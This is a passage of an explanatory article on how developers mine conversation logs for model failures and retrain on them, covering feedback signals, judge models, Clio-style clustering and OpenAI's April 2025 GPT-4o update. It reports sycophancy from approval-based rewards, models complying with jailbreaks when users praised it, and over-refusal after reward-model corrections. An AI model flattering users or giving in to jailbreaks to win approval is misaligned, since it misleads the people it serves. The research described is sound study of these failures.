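# Mining Conversation Logs for Model Failures and Retraining on Them

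## Conversation logs, fixed weights and retraining

Companies that run AI chatbots and coding agents keep conversation logs, which contain users' messages and the model's replies. When the model works as an agent (a system that acts through software tools), the log also includes the tools it called and what they returned. Many logs also carry some sign of quality, such as a thumbs-down, a correction from the user, or a score from a second model that the company uses as a judge. Developers search the logs for recurring failures, meaning replies or actions that don't meet the user's goal, get facts wrong, or break the developer's own rules. They can then use what they find to guide the training of the next version.

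Nobody can read all of these logs. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) alone analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Agent logs are fewer but harder to handle, because one run may depend on hundreds of tool calls and on the earlier state of files that have since changed.

### Why a deployed model does not learn from its users

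A language model is a network of simple units. Each connection between units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit's activity affects the other's. Training adjusts the weights, which stay fixed once the developer releases the model. *Teaching AI to learn*, from the news site Transformer, points out that telling a model in a chat that it did a good job doesn't change its weights.

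The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual development cycle using an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot. Its developers train it, freeze the weights, evaluate it and release it. People use the frozen CodeBot for months. Eventually the developers collect feedback, then train, evaluate and release a second version. Outsiders often cannot tell how often companies do this, because companies disclose little about their updates.

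Memory features make it easy to miss that a model's weights stay fixed during use. A chatbot that greets a returning user by name has looked the name up in a separate store and added it to its context, the text the model takes in before it replies. If the note is deleted, the chatbot no longer has the name. *How we teach AI models* (Robinson, 2026) describes agents that use stored notes in the same way, reading files of rules and skills at the start of a job. Such notes can change what a model does for one user or one company without changing its weights.

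Developers could let the weights change during use. Goedecke, in *What's so hard about continuous learning?*, argues that the mechanics are simple, because developers can feed new conversations through the existing training process. Making the model better this way is difficult. Training runs go wrong and need people to step in, and a model that updated itself on whatever came in could easily get worse. An attacker could also plant text that alters the weights and does its harm much later. And neural networks tend to lose old abilities when they learn new ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Safety training could be lost too, because it is stored in the same weights as everything else.

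### Post-training and embeddings

Developers first train a model on an enormous collection of text, which it learns to predict. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. In May 2025, OpenAI said it post-trained ChatGPT with supervised fine-tuning on a broad set of ideal replies, followed by reinforcement learning with reward signals from several sources.

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies a prompt and a good reply written by a person or another model. Training adjusts the weights so that the model assigns a higher probability to each piece of that reply, given the prompt and the pieces before it. The model learns by imitation, so the examples limit what it can learn.

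In reinforcement learning, the model produces replies, a scoring procedure gives each one a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may come from a mechanical check, such as whether code passes its tests, from a model that grades against a written rubric, or from users. A badly chosen reward can make the model behave worse. OpenAI had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down signals in shaping GPT-4o. After a 2025 update made the model sycophantic, meaning excessively flattering and agreeable, the company acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

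Finding failures requires a way to compare texts by meaning. The usual tool is an embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. A common measure of closeness between two lists a and b is the cosine, (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖), which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose "Can I return opened headphones?" has the embedding (0.8, 0.6) and "Will you take back a used headset?" has (0.6, 0.8). Their cosine is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. A request to repair a Python script, at (0.8, −0.6), has a cosine of only 0.28 with the headphones question. Software can therefore group the two questions about returns even though they share no words.

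### The loop, with one failure followed through it

The work has eight stages: record, detect, group or classify, diagnose, build data, retrain, test, and release. Suppose a customer asks a shop's language model whether she can return headphones she has opened. The model wrongly replies that the shop refunds opened electronics within 60 days. The shop's policy page, which the model could have searched, allows refunds only for sealed boxes returned within 14 days.

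The log contains the question and the reply, with no search before the reply. The customer thanks the model and leaves, so nothing looks wrong yet. The failure may go undetected until she returns three weeks later to complain that staff turned her away, or until a judge model compares the reply with the policy page. *Pioneer Agent* (2026) describes a system that automates much of the loop for small language models, starting by dividing judged records into a failing set and a passing set.

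One invented refund rule is an anecdote. If the developer already suspects the problem, a classifier (a model that labels replies as showing a named failure) can look for more cases. If nobody has thought of it, the developer can group the failing conversations and see what turns up. Embeddings help, but they can group by the wrong thing. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) tried a standard embedding-based method, BERTopic, on written explanations of robots' failures. One of the resulting groups had keywords such as "water", "mug", "pot" and "sink", another "bread", "slice" and "toaster". Those are kitchen objects. The paper's own method sorted the failures into kinds such as failed grasps, wrong choice of tool and misidentified objects, which an engineer can act on. (The comparison comes from the proposers of the rival method, though the keyword lists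 are telling enough by themselves.)

Grouping by topic would cause the same problem with the shop's failure. A group labelled "headphone returns" would mix good replies with bad ones and leave out a travel assistant that invents a visa rule. *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (2026) addresses this in its written instructions to the model that sorts failures. The model must group them by "reusable failure mechanism", regardless of topic or wording, and describe each group well enough that another model could produce new failures of the same kind without seeing the original. Under this rule, the group would be something like "states a specific policy without having looked it up", which would include the visa case.

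Diagnosis means finding out why the failure happens and whether training can fix it. The model may never search, or it may have searched and found an outdated page, in which case somebody should correct the page instead of retraining the model. For this reason, *Pioneer Agent* marks each category of failure as fixable or external, then tests the live model with new questions to confirm that the weakness is systematic. A developer could test a model the same way by making up a dozen shops, each with its own policy, and asking about all of them.

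The developer can then build training data from synthetic scenarios, which are invented conversations with the same pattern but a different shop, product or wording. Copying the customer's conversation itself into the training set would mostly teach the model about headphones. Some scenarios should have a policy that settles the question and some should not, or the model may learn that "I don't know" is always the safe answer. The developer can attach an example reply to each scenario for supervised fine-tuning, or a reward for replies that match the policy and admit when it doesn't settle the question.

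Retraining mixes the new scenarios with older material, partly to prevent forgetting. The choice of data also matters. *Pioneer Agent* reports that with naive retraining on all available data, performance fell sharply at the first noisy stage. A large company would probably release the refund fix together with many others. OpenAI, for example, tests minor adjustments to training separately and then combines them into one updated model.

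The developer has to test whether the model still invents rules in cases it did not train on, and whether anything else got worse, which is easy to neglect. A model that now searches the policy before every reply might be slower, or might search when a customer only wants to say thank you. The developer can release the new version gradually, keeping some users on the old one to compare results, and then starts recording new conversations again.

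### Analysing, testing and training are separate uses

A developer that "uses" conversation logs may analyse them, test a new model on them or train on them, and the consequences for the user differ.

Analyzing conversation logs can show a company that its model invents refund rules, for example, but the analysis does not itself change the model. The output may be a count or a description of a pattern. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), for instance, groups conversations automatically and shows analysts only the higher-level groups.

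Developers can test a new model on old conversations. OpenAI takes recent conversations, removes the older model's reply, and has the new model write its own. Staff then search the new replies for failures and estimate how often each kind will occur after release. Across several releases, the median error was a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically be estimated as 15 or about 6.7 in 100,000. The method does not work for failures rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. OpenAI removed identifying details first and used only chats from users who allow their data to be used to improve models, even though replaying a conversation does not change a model's weights.

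Replay is harder with agents because their tools can have real effects. A test of the shop's assistant, for example, could issue real refunds. When OpenAI replayed 120,000 of its employees' coding-agent runs, it used a second language model to simulate the tools' responses. Given access to the original run, the files as they were at the time and a database of earlier tool responses, this model simulated the tools well enough that a discriminator could barely tell simulated runs from real ones.

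Of the three uses, only training changes the weights, so only training can put a user's words into a model that other people will use. Some practices do not fit neatly into one category. If an analyst reads a description of the refund failure and commissions synthetic scenarios for training, the model is not trained on any customer's text, but the fix would not exist without those customers. When a thumbs-down feeds into a reward, the model is trained on a person's reaction, possibly without any of the text that person wrote. Asking which of the three uses a company has in mind is more informative than asking whether it "uses" conversations, but it will not settle every case.

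### Why speed matters

A model keeps making an error while developers prepare the fix. If the refund error occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies and the model gives five million replies a day, it invents 500 rules daily. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in roughly its first year, or one about every ten weeks. A failure that waited ten weeks for the next release would reach about 35,000 replies. In the meantime, a developer can sometimes correct the failure by changing the model's written instructions, which is quick and easy to undo. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* reports that repairs of this sort are already arriving, while routine changes to the weights of deployed models are still harder.

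### Is retraining a slow form of learning?

The length of that gap also matters to a wider dispute about what fixed weights imply. *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (Patel, 2025) argues that the inability to learn on the job severely limits what language models can do. Patel compares this to a saxophone teacher who gives each student one attempt, sends the student away at the first mistake, and writes down what went wrong for the next student, who must read the notes and then play Charlie Parker without practice. Nobody would learn the instrument that way. Patel thinks human workers become valuable by building up context and examining their own failures. In June 2025 he gave even odds that AI would match them at this by 2032.

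Shapira, in *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, presents the view of Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at the Astera Institute, that language models will plateau before they become truly dangerous. According to Shapira, Byrnes still estimates the probability of doom at 90%. He expects the threat to come from a different, more brain-like kind of AI, in which learning and acting would be a single process.

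Goedecke replies that a company's models may be learning even though each released version is frozen. He guesses that OpenAI trains GPT-5 constantly in the background, at least partly on outputs from ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex, and that some of the resulting snapshots become the next releases. "In one sense, that's continuous learning!" he writes. *Prosaic Continual Learning* extends the idea, arguing that if the time between releases shrank from fifty days to a day and then to an hour, with each model passing its lessons to the next, the process would become functionally the same as learning on the job.

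Patel considered a version of this in a later essay, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), where agents work and bring what they learn back to a central "hive mind" model. He expected diminishing returns, since the second thousand AI consultants would learn less that was new than the first thousand. A commenter on the essay argued that such a collective might need a thousand times more data than a person to acquire a skill, but could still acquire it sooner because tens of thousands of copies would be gathering the data.

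The disagreement is largely about what kind of lesson the model needs to learn. Retraining on pooled conversations suits the refund failure, because "look up the policy before stating it" applies in every shop. It is a poor way to teach the model that one particular shop makes exceptions for regular customers. Patel's argument concerns this kind of local knowledge, and his example is a laboratory where recognising a certain cell depends on how that lab prepares its slides. No developer will build a training run for each such task. Goedecke sees continuous learning inside the labs, but he agrees that training a model on a single company's code does not reliably make it understand that code. *Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes keeping local knowledge in notes and documents and relying on each new release for general improvement. This could work well if models become good at writing notes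 for their successors, though Patel doubts that a summary can hold that much.

A model with fixed weights cannot learn anything new, but its successor can, which weakens the argument that such a model must be harmless. This does not refute Byrnes on danger, because his claim is about how far language models can go at all. Fixed weights do help safety evaluators, because the model they test is the same one people later use. Each new release is a different model, though, and the faster developers retrain and release, the less time evaluators have to test each one.

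## What counts as a failure, and which signals reveal it

A reply or action counts as a failure only if it falls short of a stated standard, which can be what the user wanted, what is true, or what the developer's rules require. The invented refund policy failed all three standards.

These standards often conflict. If a user asks for a two-line summary and the model writes two accurate pages, the reply contains no errors and breaks no rules, but it isn't what the user asked for. If a company restricts its cooking assistant to questions about food and the assistant gives a user sound tax advice, the user is happy and the advice is correct, but the assistant has broken its rules. An analyst who counts "failures" without naming the standard will combine these two cases in a total that engineers can't do much with.

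What the user wanted is the hardest to pin down, because people leave things out of their requests. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan. Calling the first recipe a failure would be harsh. They had a language model judge whether real complaints would apply to everyone who asked the same question, and it judged that 47.9% would. By this estimate, slightly more than half of complaints reflect one person's preferences. A developer could store those preferences in a memory feature, but shouldn't train them into the model for everyone.

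A correct refusal that the user dislikes is harder to classify. Suppose someone asks for help getting into an ex-partner's email account and the model declines. The reply can rightly be called a failure because it doesn't meet the user's goal, or a success because it follows the developer's rules. The developer has to decide beforehand which standard takes priority. Otherwise, every angry response to a refusal is recorded as evidence against refusing.

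A flattering reply can please the user and still be a failure. For example, a user might share a weak business plan and click thumbs-up when the model calls it brilliant. The praise is false, and it doesn't help the user build a business that works, which is presumably what they want. Approval therefore doesn't always mean that a reply served the user's goal, though sometimes it does, as when someone shares a birthday poem for their grandmother and may want only encouragement.

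An error that nobody notices is hard to find, even though it clearly counts as a failure. If the model gives a wrong date and the user copies it into an essay, the reply is false, but nothing in the log shows that.

### Thumbs up and thumbs down

Explicit feedback is a judgement that a user gives on purpose, usually by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Implicit feedback is anything else a user does that a developer can read as a judgement, such as complaining, asking again or undoing an edit.

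Few users click to give feedback. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) cites an estimate that 1–3% do. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied 372 developers using a coding assistant inside Google over nine weeks. The developers rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%.

The users who leave ratings are also unrepresentative. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) reports that most are either very satisfied or very dissatisfied, and that a simple average of their ratings can be 40 to 50 percentage points away from the system's true quality. For example, suppose 900 of 1,000 replies are good, and users rate 1% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. The developer then receives nine thumbs up and ten thumbs down, which gives an approval rate of 47% instead of 90%.

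How often users give feedback also depends on the subject of the conversation. Users of Meta's chatbot attach a heart to about 0.1% of messages. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, found that the hearts cluster in recommendations, personal writing and conversations where people bond with the AI, and that users often send them to say goodbye. Someone fixing a spreadsheet is unlikely to send one. Thumbs ratings also come without a reason, so a thumbs-down for a false answer looks the same as one for a proper refusal.

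### Complaints and repeated requests

Users reveal more in their next message than they do with feedback buttons. Much of what outsiders know about these messages comes from *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a public dataset. The researchers put two free chatbots online, running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, for people who agreed to have their conversations collected and released. Between April 2023 and May 2024 they gathered about a million conversations from some 205,000 internet addresses. About 22% of the data came from the United States, 16% from Russia and 10% from China. Users didn't need an account, which may have attracted people who wanted to stay anonymous; automated filters flagged more than 10% of user messages as toxic. Only about 41% of the conversations went beyond one exchange, so most have no next message to read.

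Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, sampled about 27,000 English conversations from a later version of WildChat that runs to August 2025. More than a fifth came from either a viral prompt for the image generator Midjourney or what looks like a bot in a chat group for the game Blockman Go. They excluded both from most of their analysis, but note that a product team might well want to keep them.

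In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat. About 82% were neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. They then read 200 of the messages and found that roughly 86% of the neutral ones were new requests unrelated to the previous reply. These requests don't show whether the reply failed, because a user may move on after getting the right answer or after giving up.

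The 17% depends a good deal on what counts as a complaint. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, count a rephrased request or a request for missing information as negative feedback. In 109 conversations they labelled by hand, more than half of the users' later messages contained feedback, nearly all of it negative.

Some complaints are unjustified. Peng and colleagues found that users sometimes objected when a model had correctly refused a sensitive request. They corrected 572 such complaints among about 186,000 pieces of feedback, or about 0.3%, before using the feedback to train two reward models, which score replies during training. Even so few corrections had a large effect. On test pairs where refusing was right, the smaller reward model scored the refusal higher 90.4% of the time, compared with 28.5% when trained without the corrections. But on harmless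 requests, it scored the helpful answer higher only 72.0% of the time, down from 97.0%. Correcting these complaints may therefore make a model refuse too often, though leaving them uncorrected may mean it doesn't refuse when it should.

Complaints about refusals may be uncommon. Liu and colleagues found that refusals made up less than 3% of replies in the conversations they sampled and were no more frequent before negative feedback than elsewhere. But the WildReward result suggests that even a few can matter a lot.

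A dissatisfied user may also write nothing that looks like a complaint. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could recognise a user's dissatisfaction with a reply from the user's next message. It used 824 messages from ChatGPT conversations in which the users themselves had marked the replies that dissatisfied them. The measure was the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the share of flagged messages that are correctly flagged, averaged as the detector flags more messages. Random guessing would score 17.8%. A small model trained for the task scored about 33%, and GPT-5.1, working from instructions, about 26%. GPT-5.1's score fell to about 20% when it was also shown the previous reply, apparently because it mistook changes of topic for complaints, including one message that was only a pasted line of code.

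Peng and colleagues found that their own classifier accurately recognised complaints that users had written down. Saito and colleagues tried to detect dissatisfaction that users had felt, which is much harder. One user in their data, given an Instagram bio for a watch shop, replied with the single word "SHORTER". A detector given only that word has little evidence of how the user felt, and some of their methods improved considerably when they could compare a message with the user's previous one.

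At Google, Nam and colleagues found positive or negative sentiment in about 8% of turns, more than 13 times as many as had a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating. Nearly all of it was negative. Their software initially misclassified pasted error messages as anger, so they added a step to separate the developer's own words from computer output. Its labels then matched human judgement in 75% of a sample. They warn that a developer can be frustrated by a correct answer or pleased with a subtly wrong one, because sentiment records how a reply seemed to the user.

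Repeated and rephrased requests are even weaker evidence, because people also ask again when they think of something better to ask for. In *MonitrLLM* (2026), a pilot study in which participants reported how their chats had gone, 61.5% of conversations included at least one follow-up. Participants reported failures more often in these conversations (30%) than in single exchanges (12%), but most conversations with follow-ups had no reported failure.

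All of these signals overrepresent users who challenge the chatbot's replies. In *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof had a model rate each user's skill. Conversations by the most skilled users contained a failure 64% of the time, compared with 24% for the least skilled, probably because skilled users attempt harder tasks and check the results. About 59% of the most skilled users' failures were visible in what they wrote, compared with 12% for the least skilled. The comparison is partly circular, since the model counted refining and questioning a reply as signs of skill. Even so, a developer who mines complaints will hear mostly from skilled users and may keep fixing their problems while less skilled users accept wrong answers.

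### Edits kept or undone

When a model writes code or text inside an editor, the software can record whether the user keeps it. Collecting this signal takes no effort from the user, and the makers of the code editor Cursor use it as a reward in training. Nam and colleagues consider the acceptance rate a useful measure for autocomplete, where each suggestion is either taken or not. It works less well for conversation, because a developer who asks why a program crashes may get an excellent explanation without accepting any code.

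A kept edit can also contain a bug that nobody finds for a month, and a user may undo a good edit after a change of plan. Edit records over-represent programmers and others who work in documents the software can monitor, and they omit users who don't edit anything, such as someone asking about a rash. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* studies mouse and eye movements during reading as a substitute for clicks, which search engines learn from but chatbots rarely receive. Training on the mouse data produced replies that human annotators scored higher, but a user's attention to a reply is weak evidence that the reply is correct.

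### A model's judgement of the transcript

A judge model can read every conversation, including those where the user never reacts. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to judge 100,000 English conversations from WildChat. The judge flagged failures in 63% of them. Of those, 79% contained no overt sign of a problem from the user, 12% were plainly visible failures, and the rest were mixed. Common types included the "silent mismatch", where a plausible reply answers a different question from the one the user meant, and the "confidence trap", where the user accepts a wrong answer that the model states with complete confidence.

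The 79% invisible share needs careful interpretation, partly because about 63% of the sampled conversations had only one user message, so those users had no chance to complain in the log. Among longer conversations, the invisible share was 50%. The most common type of invisible failure was the "walkaway", an abrupt and unexplained ending, but satisfied people also leave without a word, and no user confirmed any of the verdicts. Opus and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 agreed on 94% of conversations when they worked from the same short list of warning signs, but on only 86% when they judged from the transcripts directly.

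Potts and Sudhof also replaced the old replies in 2,000 single-message conversations with replies from newer models. The failure rate dropped from 41.7% to under 10%. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but visible ones were very unlikely because the simulated exchanges had no second user message. The judges marked Claude Sonnet 4.6 as delivering more than the user asked for in 27.9% of cases, up from 17.2% for the original replies.

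A judge misses errors that it can't check from the transcript. One MonitrLLM participant had a conversation that looked productive, sent 16 follow-ups and rated it 4 out of 5, but noted separately that about 10% of the content was inaccurate, including citations. A judge also tends to miss mistakes that it would make itself, so the failures it finds over-represent those that are easy for it to recognise. Potts and Sudhof could use judges far more capable than the models they were judging, but a company checking its newest model can't.

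### Can feedback improve the model?

Liu and colleagues tested both detecting users' dissatisfaction and training on it, using WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations from a site where visitors compare chatbots. They found that feedback was informative about users. Praise was rare and did not always indicate a good reply. In the LMSYS data, many of the prompts that led to praise were jailbreaks, attempts to talk a model into something it should refuse, and users praised the model for giving in. Rewarding every praised reply would therefore have rewarded the model for complying with jailbreaks.

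For training, the researchers took replies that had drawn a complaint and had GPT-4o-mini write better ones, either with the complaint in view or from the original request alone. They then fine-tuned two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 conversations at a time. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions written by people, using the complaints in WildChat raised Vicuna's score from 6.38 to 6.86 and Mistral's from 5.77 to 6.32. On WildBench, which has longer and harder requests from real users, using the complaints lowered Vicuna's score from 28.0 to 23.4 and Mistral's from 51.7 to 31.8. Rewriting replies to randomly chosen requests worked better on WildBench than concentrating on replies that had drawn complaints.

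Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state what the user wants, so a model trained to guess unstated wishes may follow instructions less closely. Their detector may also have introduced some of the noise. On fully labelled conversations, it found only about 36% of the messages containing feedback, and about 61% of its flags were correct.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues think the scoring is to blame. They deliberately damaged good replies, for example by removing the condition from a database command so that it would delete every account instead of only the inactive ones. Then they asked models to improve the replies with and without a user's complaint. The complaint raised the repair rate from 86% to 96% for a large model and from 43% to 78% for a small one. On real conversations, the rate rose from 70% to 89% and from 26% to 53%. They then selected the cases where only the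 version written with the complaint had fixed the problem, and asked a judge model to choose between the two versions. In the real conversations, it picked the fixed reply 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one, seemingly because style influenced its choice.

This is a fair challenge to Liu and colleagues, who also relied on models for their scores. It doesn't overturn the WildBench result, since Don-Yehiya and colleagues revised individual replies with the complaint visible and did not retrain a model. In their check on the real conversations, human annotators also agreed with the results only slightly better than chance. Peng and colleagues provide better evidence for training on feedback. They discarded neutral messages and corrected unjustified complaints before using the feedback. Their reward model beat much larger ones on some tests but not all, and training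 with it improved another model's mathematics, instruction following and creative writing. Feedback may well be useful for training after this sort of cleaning, but raw feedback seems unlikely to help.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o in a product that 500 million people were using each week. The update combined changes to the handling of user feedback, memory and fresher data, among others. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

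The update then went through OpenAI's usual reviews. Tests on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage with everyone else's. These users seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were mostly worried about its tone, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The release process had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update on the strength of the test results, despite the few testers' concerns.

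The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

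User approval was part of both the training reward and the A/B test used to decide whether to release the model. A model that has learned to please people will do well on a test of whether they are pleased, so the A/B test could not have caught this problem and may have hidden it. Anthropic's researchers had already found that people sometimes prefer a flattering answer to a correct one. But OpenAI's account doesn't show that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone were responsible, because several changes were made together, and the company says that memory made the flattery worse in some cases.

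Meta's work with heart reactions comes closer to isolating the effect. Han and colleagues trained a model to predict which replies would receive a heart, then used its predictions as a reward with zero, moderate or aggressive weight, keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety the same. In a live test, users of the moderate version sent 9.7% more hearts than users of the baseline, and users of the aggressive version sent 28% more. The replies became more "positive and bubbly", and when the weight on hearts was too high, the model began ending its messages with "Bye! Sending Love!" Helpfulness scores fell as that weight rose, and both versions did somewhat worse on safety.

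Approval does carry some information. In Meta's data, users who gave more hearts on their first day were somewhat more likely to be active the following week, and OpenAI still believes a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Han and colleagues recommend checking predicted hearts before a release, but only alongside separate tests of helpfulness, factuality and safety. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and block a launch over problems such as hallucination or deception, even if the A/B test results looked good.

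## Grouping conversations to find failures nobody was looking for

Clustering can reveal failures that nobody suspected. Software groups similar conversations, a language model describes each group, and an analyst reads the descriptions for possible problems.

Grouping can also reveal patterns that no single conversation shows. Anthropic's clustering system, Clio, found a large cluster of conversations from many accounts, all requesting search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke the rules by itself. Staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were coordinated, and removed them. In that case the users were at fault, but a model's failures can be just as hard to recognise one conversation at a time.

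### How Clio works

Clio takes a sample of conversations and extracts facets, or attributes, from each. Software can count the turns, but a model has to work out the topic or the language. For the facet Anthropic calls "request", a small model, Claude 3 Haiku, reads the transcript and answers the question "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?" It answers in at most two sentences and leaves out names and other identifying details. For example, one user in the public WildChat data asked, in broken English, how to "solve gpu consume" when fine-tuning a model. The summary describes a request for code or guidance on reducing GPU consumption during fine-tuning.

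An embedding model then turns each summary into a list of 768 numbers. It embeds only the summary, so anything the summary leaves out cannot affect the grouping.

Clio groups the embeddings with an algorithm called k-means. The analyst chooses the number of clusters, k, and the algorithm looks for the grouping that minimises

J = Σⱼ Σ_{v ∈ Cⱼ} ‖v − cⱼ‖²

Here Cⱼ is the j-th cluster, v is the embedding of one summary in it, and cⱼ is the cluster's centre, the average of its members. J is the total squared distance between the summaries and the centres of their clusters. The usual procedure starts with k centres. It assigns each summary to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its new members, and repeats these two steps until nothing changes. Neither step can increase J, so the procedure always stops, though not always at the best possible grouping. Different starting centres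 can produce different clusters.

An analyst can't use the formula to work out how many kinds of conversation there are, because the lowest achievable J keeps falling as k rises and reaches zero when every summary has its own cluster. Anthropic adjusts k to the size of the dataset and keeps the values secret, because an attacker could use them to estimate how much coordinated abuse would escape notice. The company's researchers think conversations form a continuum without natural gaps, but they found that k-means still picked out useful neighbourhoods in it.

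A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then writes a name and a short description for each cluster. It receives 50 summaries from inside the cluster and the 50 closest summaries from outside, and the name and description should fit the first set but not the second. Without the outside summaries, it might give two neighbouring clusters the same name, such as "Help with code".

A big dataset can produce thousands of clusters, so Clio arranges them in a hierarchy. It sorts the clusters into neighbourhoods of about 40, asks Claude to propose broader categories for each neighbourhood, merges duplicates, assigns every cluster to the category that fits it best, and renames the categories to match their contents. Then it repeats the process one level up. The GPU question went into a cluster about technical guidance on language models, then into one about machine learning, and finally into "Explain concepts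 and solve problems across diverse fields". That last description is too broad to act on, so an analyst has to look at the lower levels.

Finally, Clio places the clusters on a two-dimensional map, with similar ones close together. The analyst can zoom in and colour the map by another facet, such as the share of conversations in which the model refused. Most analysts see only the descriptions of clusters above a minimum size, which is one of several privacy protections.

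### Accuracy and cost

Anthropic tested Clio on 19,476 synthetic transcripts that Claude had written in 15 languages to fit 20 known categories. Clio put 94% in the right category, where random guessing would score 5%. Accuracy was above 92% in every language. It was 84% on a similar set about harmful subjects. The researchers think this was partly because Claude was evasive about such subjects, both when writing the transcripts and when summarising them.

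The 94% comes from a test in which Clio formed its own small clusters but sorted them into the 20 correct categories, which the researchers had given it, so it doesn't measure discovery. When Clio had to invent the categories as well, most were sensible, but it put many questions about geopolitics under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues". These tests also covered what people were talking about, not how replies went wrong.

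People checked each step by hand and judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate. The most common error was omitting some of the requests in long conversations about several subjects. In 183 clusters, an average of about 3% of the conversations did not clearly belong.

Anthropic estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81, including $45 for extracting the facets. Both the accuracy and the cost date from 2024 and depend on that year's models and prices. In *CALLIOPE*, Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues (2026) at Google processed a dataset of more than a million utterances. This cost about $40 with Urania, a relative of Clio, and about $175 with their own system, Calliope. Utterances are much shorter than conversations, so these figures aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's, but cost is unlikely to stop a large company from doing this.

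Calliope doesn't use embeddings. Cohen and colleagues argue that Clio's method loses information, because a model writes a rich description, the embedding reduces it to a point in space, and another model then has to reconstruct what the points have in common. In Calliope, a model extracts keywords from each conversation, proposes categories from the most frequent keywords, and sorts the conversations into them. The researchers tested the clusters with two games. In one, a judge model sees several conversations from one cluster and one from another, and has to pick out the one that doesn't belong. In the other, it has to match a set of conversations to the right cluster description. Calliope did about as well as Urania at the first and better at the second. Urania adds mathematical privacy protection, which makes clustering harder, so these results are weaker evidence of how Calliope compares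 with Clio.

### The facet decides what the search can find

The request facet is a poor way to find failures because a summary of what the user wanted may not mention what the model did. As an example, four invented conversations each have two simplified embeddings, one from a summary of the topic and the other from an answer to the question "How did the reply go wrong?"

| Conversation | Topic | Topic embedding | How the reply went wrong | Failure embedding |
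|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Returning headphones | (1, 0) | Stated a rule without looking it up | (1, 0) |
| B | Returning headphones | (1, 0.2) | Answered in the wrong language | (0, 1) |
| C | Getting a visa | (0, 1) | Stated a rule without looking it up | (1, 0.2) |
| D | Getting a visa | (0.2, 1) | Answered in the wrong language | (0.2, 1) |

With the topic embeddings and k = 2, pairing A with B gives a centre of (1, 0.1). Each is 0.1 away from it, which adds 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 to J. C and D add another 0.02, for a total of 0.04. Pairing A with C and B with D would give 1.64, so k-means groups the conversations by topic, and each cluster contains one invented rule and one reply in the wrong language. Changing only the question, to get the failure embeddings, reverses the result. Pairing A with C and B with D now gives 0.04, and the topic pairs give 1.64.

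The effect matters more at scale. Suppose 100,000 conversations fall into 100 topics of 1,000 each, and the model invents a rule in ten conversations on each topic. Only 1% of each topic cluster would show the problem, so an analyst browsing by topic would probably miss it. Grouping the conversations by how the reply went wrong could put all 1,000 cases in one cluster.

In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of facet on real conversations. The Stanford researchers wrote the questions, and Anthropic ran Clio on 249,834 conversations from April and May 2026 and shared only the cluster-level results with the researchers. The first question screened for any "friction", such as a misunderstanding, a wrong output or an unmet expectation, and 49.7% of the conversations had some. For these, a model described what specifically went wrong and separately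 identified the root cause. The instructions were to name clusters after general patterns, so "AI provides outdated syntax" would become "Incorrect or outdated information".

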